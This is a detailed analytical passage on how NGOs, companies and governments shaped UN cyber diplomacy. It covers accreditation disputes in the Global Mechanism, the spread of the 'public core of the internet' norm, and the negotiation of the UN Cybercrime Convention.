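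Their best argument is that small, poorer countries may meet outside experts only at the UN, while rich governments can call in their own companies and researchers at home. Kiribati's delegate said that outside technical partners had helped to shape the country's cyber strategy and laws. She accepted that any state may object, but said of unexplained objections that "silence costs the rest of us a great deal". Tallberg and colleagues describe the same exchange of information for access. Here, however, a government that does not need the information can block access, and so keep the information from governments that want it.

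### Fourteen speakers, four minutes each

The accredited organisations had their session on the afternoon of 22 July. According to the United Nations transcript, fourteen had asked to speak, and López gave them four minutes each, or just under an hour in total in a five-day meeting. Speakers included the Internet Society, FIRST, ICANN (which coordinates the internet's domain names), an Italian security company and a Moscow university that trains diplomats. Human-rights groups such as Access Now and the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) advocated for the people most harmed by spyware and surveillance.

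Some speakers made specific proposals. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, which mediates in armed conflicts, wanted the forum to work out confidence-building measures for cyberspace after a war. Its speaker said that ceasefire monitors can count guns and follow troops but cannot watch computer code. The youth organisations asked for a funded programme to bring young people into the forum. The Moscow university called for a binding treaty. The Kenya ICT Action Network asked to meet the chair every three or six months, and López replied that she had heard the request "loud and clear". But speakers spent much of the hour describing their organisations and repeating that stakeholders should take part.

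Six delegations replied, all of them supporters of wider access. Mexico's reply was the most useful to the NGOs because its delegate told them what he needed. He asked for contributions on the specific issues under discussion, which officials could use in their technical work at home, and for examples of guides or methods suited to a developing country. Chatham House, the London institute, suggested a manual on applying particular norms and offered to help map what already existed. Developing Capacity, a small consultancy, pointed to an online library with 74 documents on the subject. According to Rietig's study of climate talks, advice has the most effect before officials settle their position, and an NGO that answers a request like Mexico's may reach them by then.

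### Ways round an objection

NGOs can take part most widely through the chair's informal meetings. NAIIS counted over 130 representatives of states, UN bodies and NGOs at the one held online on 17 July. Two accredited NGOs gave presentations, and the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) gave a shortened version of its *APC statement to the Global Mechanism* (2026). López also used her discretion to let two organisations speak at the plenary on 21 July, straight after the states' debate on threats. The EU's delegate called this very useful because both organisations addressed the subject that delegates were discussing.

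NGOs also brief delegates outside the formal meetings. During the July plenary, the Internet Society and ICANN invited them to a lunchtime session on how the internet works, organised with a UN agency and the missions of Kenya and Bulgaria. A friendly delegation can also present a blocked organisation's work. The Berlin think tank interface was not allowed to attend, but Germany's delegate told the plenary about its study of confidence-building measures. Russia or others had blocked the organisations of Hakmeh and Kaspar, who want governments to go further and include independent experts in their delegations.

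Tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary situation, let an NGO work with officials for hours instead of minutes. Developing Capacity ran a series of them during the second working group to see how states might apply the principles on capacity building they had already agreed. The series produced a Chatham House report with practical recommendations. The report may well help officials, but it came after the principles were negotiated and so could not have changed them.

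Fellowships mostly help governments. The Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship brings women from developing countries into the talks as members of their national delegations. Mauritius thanked the fellowship's donors in July. The fellows work for their governments, so the programme changes which officials attend but does not admit NGOs to the talks. An NGO that trains or advises a fellow gains at most a contact in a delegation.

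The most promising route for an NGO is to brief a thematic group as a technical expert. Speakers come from a pool of experts nominated by governments, so an organisation that Russia has blocked needs only one government to nominate its specialist. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* describes the groups as the first real attempt to build outside expertise into the forum's design, which also explains why states have fought over them. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that in March, Russia, Iran, China and Belarus wanted all governments to choose the groups' co-facilitators by consensus. López instead appointed diplomats from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands herself.

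### Looking for stakeholders' words in the results

Stakeholders published their demands on the accreditation rule while it was still a draft, so the final text is a good test of their influence. The Berlin think tank interface used its *Position Statement* to ask the chair of the second working group to publish which state had objected to which organisation, and to oblige states to give specific reasons. It also backed a proposal by Canada and Chile, supported by 41 states, for a majority vote as a last resort when consultations failed. The final annex includes none of this. Reasons are still voluntary and general, the chair has to inform only the member states, and a blocked organisation still needs consensus to get in. López posted her letter about the objections on the forum's public website, much as interface had wanted, but the annex did not require it. Because the proposal for a vote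 failed even with the support of 41 states, a lack of allies does not explain the NGOs' failure.

In the debate on 20 July 2026, at least eight delegations referred to that month's joint statement, and several repeated its point that objections do not apply to the thematic groups. But Britain based that reading on the annex and on what had happened in 2024, and governments that had spent years arguing for wider access would probably have said the same without the statement. The statement may have made their protest louder and better coordinated, but it did not get any organisation admitted.

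Another match between a proposal and the chair's plans is weak evidence of influence. On 22 July the Brazilian think tank InternetLab suggested that the thematic groups should work from questions set in advance. The chair's plans for the groups included guiding questions, and she circulated them in November. But the previous working group had also used guiding questions, so she would very likely have included them anyway.

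It is similarly unclear whether FIRST influenced the 2015 norm that protects emergency response teams. FIRST had a motive, because such teams are among its members, and some access, because its people had been taking part since 2012. But many of these teams work for governments, which had their own reasons to protect them, and the closed meetings left no public drafts to show who proposed the norm. APC claims a more modest influence, on a reference work rather than an agreement between states. It said in July that a UN research institute had drawn on its guide to gender-responsive cyber policy for a new collection of resources.

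There is therefore little evidence that stakeholders have changed a text in these talks, except in the case of the wording on the core of the internet, where the history is better documented. Secrecy is part of the reason, especially in the GGEs. But NGOs also lost on each of the main points of the accreditation rule, which was negotiated more openly and which they cared about more than almost anything else.

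### The first thematic meetings

The thematic groups were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, in New York and online, to discuss the protection of critical infrastructure. López had proposed the topic at the end of August, written to states about the pool of experts in September and sent out the guiding questions on 16 November. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a UN-backed forum open to all stakeholders. Its call for volunteers, *Expression of Interest*, shows that one of its networks was also looking for ways to bring outside views to the groups.

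The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) set out its aims for the week in *Fostering gender-responsive approaches and human rights at the UN Global Mechanism*, dated 8 December. It wanted the groups to recognise that cyber attacks harm some communities more than others, and to include human rights and gender in their recommendations on the norms. The meetings had barely begun by then, so there were no results to report. Because APC was also accredited for the plenary, its presence could not show whether the groups were open in practice to organisations that Russia had blocked. That depends on whether any of those organisations spoke. If they did, the next plenary will decide by consensus whether to keep anything they said.

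## Protecting the core of the internet

Outsiders' best-documented influence on the UN's cyber texts is a few words about the internet's shared infrastructure. The domain name system (DNS) turns a website's name into a computer's numerical address. Routing protocols find a path to that address across thousands of separate networks, and undersea cables carry most of the traffic between continents. No single country runs these systems, and a fault in one place can spread. In 2008 Pakistan tried to block YouTube for its own citizens and disrupted the site around the world. In 2016 attackers knocked out Dyn, an American DNS company, which severely disrupted internet services in the United States and caused some disruption in Europe.

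The proposed norm is that nobody should deliberately damage the core of the internet. The idea went from a Dutch research council to a private commission of experts, and then into a French-led declaration, an EU law and two UN reports, with the wording changing at every step.

### A Dutch idea

The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) is an independent body that advises the Dutch government. *The public core of the internet* (Broeders, 2015), a brief for the WRR, argued that the internet's main protocols and infrastructure are a global public good. It called for an international norm making them a "neutral zone" in which governments could not interfere in their national interests. The brief focused mainly on the threat from states, some of which censored websites by tampering with the DNS or passed copyright laws with similar side effects. Some intelligence services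 also weakened internet standards or built backdoors into equipment.

The council (WRR, 2015) presented the underlying report to the Dutch foreign minister, Bert Koenders, in March 2015. His government took up the idea and proposed such a norm to the UN expert group of 2016–2017, according to a policy brief reposted by the blog Strategic Study India (2017). That group failed to agree on a report. The Netherlands also included protection of the public core in its 2017 international cyber strategy. It took both steps before the commission published its norm.

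### Who ran the commission, and who paid

Two think tanks, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and the EastWest Institute, ran the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace. The commission's final report, *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019), lists its first funders as Microsoft, the Dutch foreign ministry and the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the internet's technical development. The French foreign ministry, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and the domain-name company Afilias joined them as partners. Switzerland, Estonia and Japan were among the sponsors. Afilias also had a seat on the management board, as CircleID's *Afilias Endorses Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace Final Report* (2019) shows. Governments had their own advisory board. Koenders was the commission's patron when it began work in February 2017.

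It had 28 members from 16 countries, nine of them American, three Dutch, two Chinese and one Russian. Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, and Latha Reddy, a former Indian deputy national security adviser, were its last co-chairs. Many members were former officials, but Anriette Esterhuysen had led the Association for Progressive Communications, and Olaf Kolkman worked for the Internet Society. Scott Charney was a Microsoft executive. Martha Finnemore, one of the two scholars behind the theory of norm cascades, was an adviser.

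The commission called itself a civil society initiative, which is true of its secretariat, but governments and companies paid for much of the work, and two funders had their own people among the members. These ties make it harder to credit NGOs with the result. They also gave the commission contacts that few NGOs have, and it met alongside conferences that officials were attending anyway.

### What the norm forbids

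The commission published its norm in New Delhi in November 2017. It asked states and everyone else not to take or knowingly permit any action that "intentionally and substantially damages the general availability or integrity" of the internet's public core. Availability means that the system works, and integrity means that it works correctly, for example that a bank's web address leads to the bank's site rather than a fraudulent copy.

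The other words limit the norm's scope. "Intentionally" excludes accidents, probably including Pakistan's mistake in 2008. The commission explained that "general availability" refers to a substantial effect on the general population, and that states supporting the norm could still carry out more limited operations. The first version also opened with "without prejudice to their rights and obligations", which the 2019 text omits.

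*Definition of the Public Core, to Which the Norm Applies* (2018), by the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, drew on a survey of experts about which infrastructure most deserved protection. It defined the public core as four things: routing, naming and numbering, the cryptography that proves identity online, and physical transmission such as cables. By 2019 the commission had added software and data centres, and its detailed list included password managers. The longer list covers more infrastructure, but it is harder for governments to accept as a description of a "core".

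The commission's norm was broader than the Dutch council's because it also covered criminals and companies, but it was also much weaker. Broeders (2021), in *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core*, explains that the words "intentionally and substantially" accommodated the many governments that let their military and intelligence services use the internet's core protocols for operations, even if those governments would not approve of serious damage to the protocols. An intelligence service that quietly diverted some internet traffic through its own country to read it would have broken the council's 2015 rule, but probably not the commission's 2017 rule. The norm had therefore lost much of its original purpose before UN diplomats began to negotiate over it.

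### Into the Paris Call and EU law

In November 2018 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a voluntary declaration of nine principles that states, companies and NGOs could sign. More than fifty states backed it at the start, and the United States joined in 2021, but Russia and China did not join. The second principle repeats the commission's clause about intentional and substantial damage almost word for word. However, the commission wanted states not to conduct or allow such activity, whereas signatories of the Paris Call agreed to work together to "prevent" it, which does not quite commit a government to refrain from attacks of its own.

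The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 put the phrase into binding law, as part of a task for the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, rather than as a prohibition. ENISA is to help develop policies that keep the "public core of the open internet" available and intact. The task uses the commission's pairing of "general availability or integrity", and the act's preamble describes the core as a global public good in words very close to the Dutch council's. Marietje Schaake, one of the commissioners, was a member of the European Parliament when it passed the act. She gave the commission a link to the parliament, but that alone does not prove that she or the commission put the phrase in the act.

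### What survived at the UN

In 2020, the UN's working group circulated a first draft of its report that mentioned the public core. By the commission's count, 18 of the 49 comments from states referred to the idea directly or indirectly. The Netherlands went furthest, copying the commission's norm into its comments and proposing it as guidance on the existing UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure.

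Some countries had concerns about the term. In February 2021, the Dutch ambassador told the working group that her government had contacted these countries and found a substitute, "the technical infrastructure essential to the general availability or integrity of the internet" (Jaarsma, *Statement by H.E. Nathalie Jaarsma*, 2021). In its *written proposals to OEWG zero draft*, the Kingdom of the Netherlands (2021) asked for this wording in the passages on threats and norms and in the recommendations.

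It got only part of this. The working group's final report, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (United Nations, 2021), called activity that affects the internet's general availability or integrity a growing concern. It mentioned "endeavouring to ensure" both in passing in its conclusions on norms, but left the subject out of its recommendations. The smaller expert group went further in its report that summer (United Nations, 2021), which used the Dutch substitute in full and gave this infrastructure as an example of what the critical-infrastructure norm may cover.

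| Text | Who should act | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch council, 2015 | Governments | Do not interfere with the internet's main protocols and infrastructure for national ends |
| Commission, 2017–2019 | States and non-state actors | Do not intentionally and substantially damage the public core, or knowingly allow others to |
| Paris Call, 2018 | All signatories | Work together to prevent such damage |
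| EU Cybersecurity Act, 2019 | ENISA | Help to develop policies that protect the public core |
| UN working group, 2021 | States | Endeavour to ensure the internet's general availability and integrity |
| UN expert group, 2021 | States | Do not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, which may include the internet's essential technical infrastructure |

The expert group's version is stronger in some respects. The norm it relied on does not require damage to be "substantial", and it also covers activity that only impairs a service. But it applies only when a state's activity is "contrary to its obligations under international law", and each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. In the Internet Governance Forum's *Protecting the Public Core* (2021), Ingmar Snabilie of the Dutch foreign ministry accurately said that the public core had become part of another norm rather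 than a separate one.

In its *Statement on the Interpretation of the Norm on Non-Interference* (2021), the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace wrote that both UN groups had endorsed fundamental parts of its norm and had called on states to abstain from such interference. That is a fair reading of the expert group's report, but it overstates the working group's brief remarks.

The same statement was mainly a protest against Russia. In September 2021 Russia had cited the public core in a paper for the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, and argued that states must guarantee its stability because cybercriminals were growing stronger. The Dutch council had wanted to keep governments away from the core, but Russia was using the same term to argue for putting them in charge of it. The commission replied that groups linked to states were behind nearly all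 known cases, and that companies and technical bodies were looking after the core well.

### Would governments have done it anyway?

The Dutch government has a better claim to the idea than the commission does. Its advisers developed the idea, and its diplomats proposed it at the UN first and later negotiated the compromise wording. The government also helped fund the commission. ICANN (2021) traced the use of the term at the UN to Dutch statements. Without the commission, the Netherlands would very probably still have raised the subject.

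The commission's claim of influence rests on its wording. The 2017 Dutch strategy called only for "restraint" in activities that could affect the core. The commission's norm contained the phrase "general availability or integrity", and some form of it appears in every later text in the table, including those that avoid the term "public core". The Netherlands also copied the commission's sentence into its UN comments before negotiating a replacement. Few claims of influence in cyber diplomacy are this well documented. However, Broeders had already used "integrity" and "availability", which are standard terms in computer security, in his 2015 brief, and the commission thanked him for guiding its work. Some of the wording may therefore also have come from the Dutch council.

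The case of France is harder to judge. Its foreign ministry was a partner of the commission, and its foreign minister helped to launch the final report in November 2019, together with his Dutch counterpart and David Koh, the head of Singapore's cyber agency (Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *GCSC Final Report now available in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish* (2020)). France could have taken the idea straight from the Dutch, but the Paris Call follows the commission's clause too closely for that to be the full explanation. Three weeks after the launch, Koh chaired the working group's meeting with stakeholders. The commission thus had supporters in influential positions, mostly because governments had been its partners from early on.

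On this evidence, the commission changed how the norm was written and probably widened its support, but it did not put the subject on the UN's agenda. An NGO with the same text but no government behind it would probably not have got as far. In its 2020 comments, the Netherlands put forward two of the commission's eight norms, this one and a ban on disrupting election systems, and the 2021 reports refer to both subjects.

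### Microsoft's treaty and what replaced it

Microsoft tried a more direct approach in February 2017, the month the commission started work. Its president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention", a treaty to protect civilians from state cyber attacks in peacetime. Governments would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure, and to report software flaws to the makers instead of hoarding them. An independent organisation would investigate attacks and publicly name the states responsible.

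No government used Microsoft's proposed treaty as a basis for negotiation. It would have required powerful states to give up tools their intelligence services valued and to accept terms that a company had designed partly for its own protection. Even governments friendly to Microsoft were reluctant to make new law. In its 2020 comments to the working group, the Netherlands denied that existing international law had any gap and said the group's draft had exaggerated support for a new legal instrument. Russia was one of the main advocates of such an instrument, which gave Western governments another reason for caution.

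Microsoft then turned to promises that companies could make without waiting for governments. In April 2018 it and 33 other firms launched the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, pledging to protect their customers everywhere and not to help governments attack innocent citizens and businesses. That November it backed the Paris Call, a declaration that placed much lighter demands on states than the proposed treaty. The accord's members also commented on the commission's draft norms. Microsoft therefore had more ways to influence the norms than an NGO usually has: it funded the commission, had an executive on it, helped to comment on its work through the accord and signed the declaration that used the commission's wording.

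Hurel and Lobato's 2018 article *Unpacking Cyber Norms* examines companies such as Microsoft as norm entrepreneurs, a role that scholars had usually given to campaigners. Companies have technical knowledge and control the systems concerned, and they can put some norms into practice themselves. But the contrast between the treaty and the Paris Call suggests that companies need a willing government as much as NGOs do when they want to bind states. The Paris Call had both a government sponsor and a softer text, so the contrast does not show which made the difference. Some of the treaty's content also reappeared in a milder form in the commission's norm on software flaws, which favours disclosure but lets states keep some flaws secret. Microsoft may not have been responsible for this, because the United States already had a procedure for such decisions.

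### Attacks and cut cables

States or their affiliates were tampering with the core of the internet while the norm was spreading. In late 2018 and early 2019, just after the launch of the Paris Call, hackers broke into Netnod, a Swedish company that provides DNS services, and used it to attack others. The commission listed the breach among the cases that investigators had linked to states.

Since the UN reports of 2021, the clearest attack on communications infrastructure has been the one on Viasat's satellite network, an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It cut off thousands of users in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia. The attack fits the expert group's norm on critical infrastructure well, but it fits the commission's norm on the core of the internet less well, because the internet as a whole kept working.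 A few days later, Ukraine asked ICANN to shut Russian domains such as .ru out of the global system. ICANN, a technical body, protected the core by refusing, saying that it had to stay neutral.

Damage to cables is harder to classify. In November 2024 two cables in the Baltic Sea failed within about a day, and suspicion fell on a Chinese cargo ship. On 25 December a power cable and several data cables between Finland and its neighbours broke, and Finnish police boarded the *Eagle S*, a tanker carrying Russian oil. Prosecutors charged three of its officers, but in October 2025 a Helsinki court ruled that it had no jurisdiction. In the Red Sea, three cables broke in early 2024, probably because a ship that Houthi forces had attacked dragged its anchor across them. The Houthis meant to hit the ship, but there is no good evidence that they meant to cut the cables.

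Kolkman had warned in 2021 that it is hard to tell whether an anchor cut a cable by accident or on purpose. The commission's norm is also easy to comply with because it includes the word "substantially", the qualifier that made it acceptable to governments. Operators can usually reroute traffic, so most people in the Baltic countries noticed little when the cables were cut. Even if a state ordered one of those cuts, it could argue that it had not substantially damaged the internet's general availability.

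No state is known to have tried to bring down the domain name system or global routing as a whole. Fear of breaking a norm may be one reason, but such an attack would also damage the attacking state's own economy. In 2019 the commission recommended that independent organisations systematically collect and publish information on violations, because reporting was mostly anecdotal.

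## The UN cybercrime treaty

The UN Convention against Cybercrime will be legally binding on the states that ratify it, once forty have done so, unlike the UN's voluntary norms against damaging critical infrastructure. Those states must criminalise hacking and certain other acts, let their police collect electronic evidence and help with one another's investigations. Many NGOs opposed the treaty at first and then spent three years trying to limit the harm it could do. They had much better access to these negotiations than to the UN's talks on state conduct in cyberspace, so the treaty is a good test of how much access helps NGOs influence the outcome.

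### From a Russian draft to a treaty

Many countries already belonged to a cybercrime treaty, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which 82 have now joined. Russia helped prepare it but never signed. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* (2026) gives one explanation, that Russian officials misread one of the convention's articles and thought it infringed their country's sovereignty. Russia wrote its own draft, presented it to a forum of security and intelligence chiefs in St Petersburg in 2016, and brought a version to the UN the next year.

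In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to have a committee draft a global treaty. The EU and the United States opposed the resolution, according to CircleID's *U.N. Approves Resolution to Combat Cybercrime Despite Opposition* (2019). More than 40 rights groups and experts had also urged governments to reject it, as many of them recalled in Fundación Karisma's *Letter to Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2022). They feared that a UN treaty would encourage governments that were already using vague cybercrime laws against their critics.

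The committee's first negotiating session opened in New York on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By April, many of the governments that had voted against the treaty were negotiating seriously, and NGOs, according to CIVICUS, turned to limiting the harm it could do. The committee agreed on a text on 8 August 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 December.

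In October 2025, 72 parties, including the EU, signed the treaty in Hanoi. By 4 December 2026, 96 had signed, but the United States had not, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. Only three states had ratified the treaty, so it still needs 37 more ratifications to take effect. The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to the United Nations' official list of parties, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*. Russia has signed, and its government planned to send the treaty to parliament, with reservations, by the end of 2026.

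### Who could take part

The rules on participation came from a dispute in the General Assembly in May 2021. Russia put forward a text based on its talks with the United States. Britain objected that the text would let any one government veto an NGO's participation, and proposed an amendment. China defended the original as open enough. The Assembly adopted the amendment by 82 votes to 33, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty*. The United States supported the amendment over its own compromise with Russia.

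Under the UN General Assembly's amended resolution, *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2021), NGOs with ECOSOC consultative status only had to register. For other NGOs, universities and companies, the chair drew up a list with the committee's secretariat, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), and sent it to governments, which could object. Any government could ask for the general basis of an objection. The whole committee then made the final decision, so a single state could not exclude an organisation, whereas in the security talks it can.

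When the committee met in February 2022 to approve the list of organisations to be admitted, Costa Rica proposed an amendment, published by the United Nations, to admit every applicant, which suggests that the chair's draft had left some out. About 200 organisations gained accreditation, according to Pavlina Pavlova, who took part in the talks and later led work on cybercrime for an alliance of NGOs. In a 2025 interview with CIVICUS, *The global reach of the UN Convention against Cybercrime*, she calls the rules a "gold standard". Far fewer spoke in any one debate. For one part of the third session, UNODC lists statements by ten organisations, including a group of technology companies, a law university in Delhi and Access Now.

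Accredited organisations could attend formal sessions, speak, and submit papers of up to 2,000 words, which UNODC posted online. The chair also consulted them between sessions. Some meetings allowed remote participation, which helped groups that could not afford to travel. Global Partners Digital's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* (2024) reports that some governments questioned this arrangement while others fiercely defended it. It also criticises the chair for sometimes calling for statements without notice, when the people who could have made them were not available.

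NGOs had less access as the negotiations became more serious. Pavlova says NGOs had very little time to speak towards the end, and governments discussed the most divisive questions in closed informal meetings. NGOs therefore couldn't observe the final compromises, although they could hear delegates state their positions in public.

### Fewer crimes, wider powers

NGOs wanted the treaty to cover only "cyber-dependent" crimes, meaning attacks on computers, networks and data, such as hacking or spreading malware. They wanted to exclude "cyber-enabled" crimes, which people can also commit without a computer, because that category could include almost anything someone says online. Some governments had proposed offences of spreading fake news, extremism and hate speech, none of which has an agreed definition. At the final session, Russia still wanted to add extremist crimes and trafficking in arms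 and drugs.

NGOs got most of what they wanted on which crimes the treaty covers. The final text covers attacks on computer systems and a limited number of cyber-enabled crimes, including fraud, child sexual abuse and sharing intimate images without consent. It no longer includes the broad speech offences. Cuba complained that the list was too short. NGOs disagreed with one another about which offences to include. The EFF (Electronic Frontier Foundation), an American digital-rights group, objected to including grooming and child abuse material, while Pavlova welcomed the offence on intimate images.

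Governments also narrowed an open-ended clause on crimes covered by other treaties. Before the final session, the CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva NGO that helps victims of cyber attacks, had warned that this clause, then Article 17, could be used to bring many more crimes under the convention. Article 4, which replaced it, covers only UN treaties that a state has already joined and specifies that it creates no new offences under the convention. EFF thought it was still unclear which treaties counted.

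Governments would probably have shortened the list of offences even without the NGOs. Western states already had a short list in the Budapest Convention and no reason to accept Russia's. Pavlova says that the new treaty takes its core from that convention, and Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024), though highly critical of the result, credits democratic states with removing the worst offences. Global Partners Digital says that rebutting the proposals took considerable analysis. That work may have helped delegations with few lawyers, but the organisation does not link any deleted offence to a particular paper or delegate.

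NGOs failed to persuade governments to limit police powers and international cooperation to the crimes listed in the treaty. Under the final text, police can use the powers to collect electronic evidence of any crime, and states can ask one another for such evidence of any "serious" crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. In CIVICUS's *Whether the Cybercrime Convention will do more good than harm*, Pavlova says that in the last rounds negotiators moved towards a shorter list of crimes combined with broad sharing of data. If they accepted one in exchange for the other, the NGOs' success in shortening the list partly undermined their effort to limit police powers and cooperation.

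Suppose a country punishes insulting its president with five years in prison. The treaty does not make insults a crime, but it counts an offence with that sentence as serious, so the country can ask another state for the emails of a journalist living there in exile. The CyberPeace Institute wanted a "dual criminality" rule, which would have required the second state to refuse unless insulting a president was also a crime under its own law. The treaty does not require states to refuse on that ground.

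### Human rights safeguards

NGOs wanted specific limits on surveillance throughout the treaty. The CyberPeace Institute asked for prior approval by a judge, time limits, independent oversight and a right to redress. It wanted governments to delete the articles on intercepting communications if they would not add such limits. The UN's human rights office shared many of the NGOs' concerns.

The main gain was a longer article on human rights, now Article 6. It requires states to apply the treaty in line with their human rights obligations. A second paragraph adds that nothing in the treaty permits "suppression of human rights or fundamental freedoms", including freedom of expression, religion and assembly. Article 24, which sets conditions for police powers, now also refers to the right to an effective remedy, but leaves most of the details to national law. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch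 told CIVICUS that even approval by an independent court is optional.

According to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*, at the final session Iraq wanted to delete the second paragraph of Article 6, Egypt wanted to remove its list of freedoms, and India wanted to replace "suppression" with "restriction". Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States were among the states that argued for explicit safeguards. Iran forced votes on deleting passages from Article 6, Article 24 and two other articles, and lost them all.

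Supporters of the safeguards could outvote Iran because of another amendment from May 2021. Brazil had persuaded the General Assembly to let the committee decide by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. Under a strict consensus rule, like the one in the security talks, Iran could have held up the whole treaty until other governments weakened these articles.

NGOs did not get everything they wanted. Costa Rica proposed letting a state refuse a request for evidence if the case concerned a political offence. France, Canada and the United States supported the proposal, but Russia, Nigeria and Pakistan opposed it, and it is not in the final text. A state may still refuse a request to protect its security or other essential interests. It may also refuse if it thinks the request could lead to persecution, but Brown points out that it does not have to.

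Global Partners Digital claims that NGOs obtained commitments from several governments and helped "insert critical baseline human rights protections" in Articles 6 and 24. This is a large claim by a participant, and there is a plausible alternative explanation. Pavlova describes the safeguards as the bare minimum that members of the Budapest Convention needed to join. If so, those governments would have insisted on something like Article 6 even without pressure from NGOs. The Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime* likewise credits the survival of the weakened safeguards to the governments that refused further changes, including Australia, Colombia, Iceland and Mexico. The NGOs have a better claim to credit for the reference to an effective remedy, because they had specifically asked for it. To confirm that claim, a researcher would need to know which delegation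 proposed the words and where it got them.

### Security researchers

Security researchers look for weaknesses in other people's systems, sometimes without asking first, so that the owners can fix them. A statement on CircleID (2024) warned that the draft treaty could expose these researchers, along with whistleblowers and journalists, to prosecution. The CyberPeace Institute asked governments to exempt work done in good faith and to define the crimes so that a conviction required both criminal intent and harm.

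The draft treaty used the phrase "without right", meaning that the accused had no permission or legal justification. A researcher who discovers that anyone can open a hospital's patient records, looks at one to make sure, and tells the hospital may have acted without right even though she meant no harm.

Governments did not adopt a general exemption. They let each state decide whether the crime of illegal access requires dishonest or criminal intent, and whether damaging data is a crime only if the harm is serious. Azerbaijan chose both limits when it ratified, while Qatar and Vietnam recorded neither. A researcher's protection may therefore depend on which country brings the charges.

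The researchers also seem to have lacked a strong government sponsor. CADE's detailed account of the final session covers arguments about human rights, child abuse images and the treaty's title, but none about security research. Technology companies and NGOs both wanted the exemption, and it is probably the clearest example in these talks of a demand with expert support that no state was willing to prioritise.

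### An unusual alliance

In these talks, NGOs worked with technology companies, which they often criticise for how they handle personal data. The CyberPeace Institute and the firms of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord issued a joint statement before the concluding session. They assessed the draft against a 2021 manifesto supported by more than 50 NGOs and companies. In November 2023, EFF's Katitza Rodriguez and the Tech Accord's Nick Ashton-Hart gave a joint interview to GZERO Media (2023). CADE reports that experts described the agreement between industry and NGOs as unprecedented.

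Rights groups and companies had overlapping but different concerns about the treaty. Rights groups feared that governments would use it to pursue critics abroad. Companies feared conflicting obligations, for example if one country demanded data that another country's law required them to protect. The International Chamber of Commerce also warned that governments could force people with technical knowledge to break security systems. Both therefore wanted fewer and more precise demands for data.

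The alliance did best when it opposed proposals that Western governments already disliked, such as the speech offences. It had a harder task on cross-border evidence, because police and prosecutors in those same countries also wanted data from abroad. Global Partners Digital noticed this division within governments and concluded that NGOs should make different arguments to diplomats and to investigators. Survey evidence from 2012 linked NGOs' ties with for-profit groups to higher self-rated influence at the UN. In the treaty negotiations, however, company support does not seem to have been enough when the security services of friendly states wanted the opposite.

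The companies also had less leverage than they suggested. Ashton-Hart told Lawfare that governments should not expect much cooperation from firms that considered the treaty harmful, since they held the data. But states that join the treaty can legally compel them to cooperate. A threat by governments to walk out would have been more powerful, but Global Partners Digital thinks some were reluctant to walk out because they wanted to show that the UN could still agree on digital issues.

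### Two verdicts on the text

Shortly before the final session, EFF (2024) called the draft a significant threat to human rights around the world. Global Partners Digital said the agreed text still fell "critically short" of the minimum that NGOs had demanded, and asked governments not to adopt or ratify it. Before the concluding session, the CyberPeace Institute had said that stakeholders were allowed to attend the negotiations but their views were not reflected in the draft.

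Others were more positive. Pavlova, who shares many of the critics' concerns, says the final document "greatly benefited" from stakeholders' comments. An article in Lawfare argues that the talks gave more countries a voice than earlier negotiations had, and that Russia failed to get a "squarely authoritarian convention". *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* (Pielemeier, Hickok and Anjum, 2026) reports that several signatories say they joined to influence how others apply the treaty, not because they endorse every provision.

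Much of the disagreement comes from what each side compares the treaty with. It is clearly better than Russia's proposals and worse than the NGOs' demands. It is harder to say whether it is better than no treaty. Victims of fraud may benefit if police can get evidence from countries outside the Budapest Convention, but exiled journalists may suffer if those countries can ask for evidence in return. The treaty has only three ratifications and is not in force, so nobody has yet seen how governments will use it. The CyberPeace Institute's complaint came before the last months of bargaining, so it does not rule out some NGO influence then.

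### Deadlock over future meetings

Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the States Parties will review how it works and consider additions to it. During the negotiations, governments disagreed about NGOs' role in that review, with Switzerland and the United States opposing Iran, according to Digital Watch. After the treaty's adoption, the committee that negotiated it had to draft the conference's rules of procedure. In June 2025, NGOs sent an open letter, published by Global Partners Digital (2025), asking the committee to copy the best features of its own rules on participation. NGOs could not attend the informal talks that followed in Vienna.

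The committee met there from 26 to 30 January 2026 and failed to agree. Tennant (2026), who writes for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, an NGO, describes two camps. The EU, other Western states, Japan and some Latin American countries wanted automatic entry for NGOs with consultative status and broad participation by others. Russia, Iran, North Korea and the African Group, represented by Egypt, wanted much stricter vetting. The United States did not take part in the discussions.

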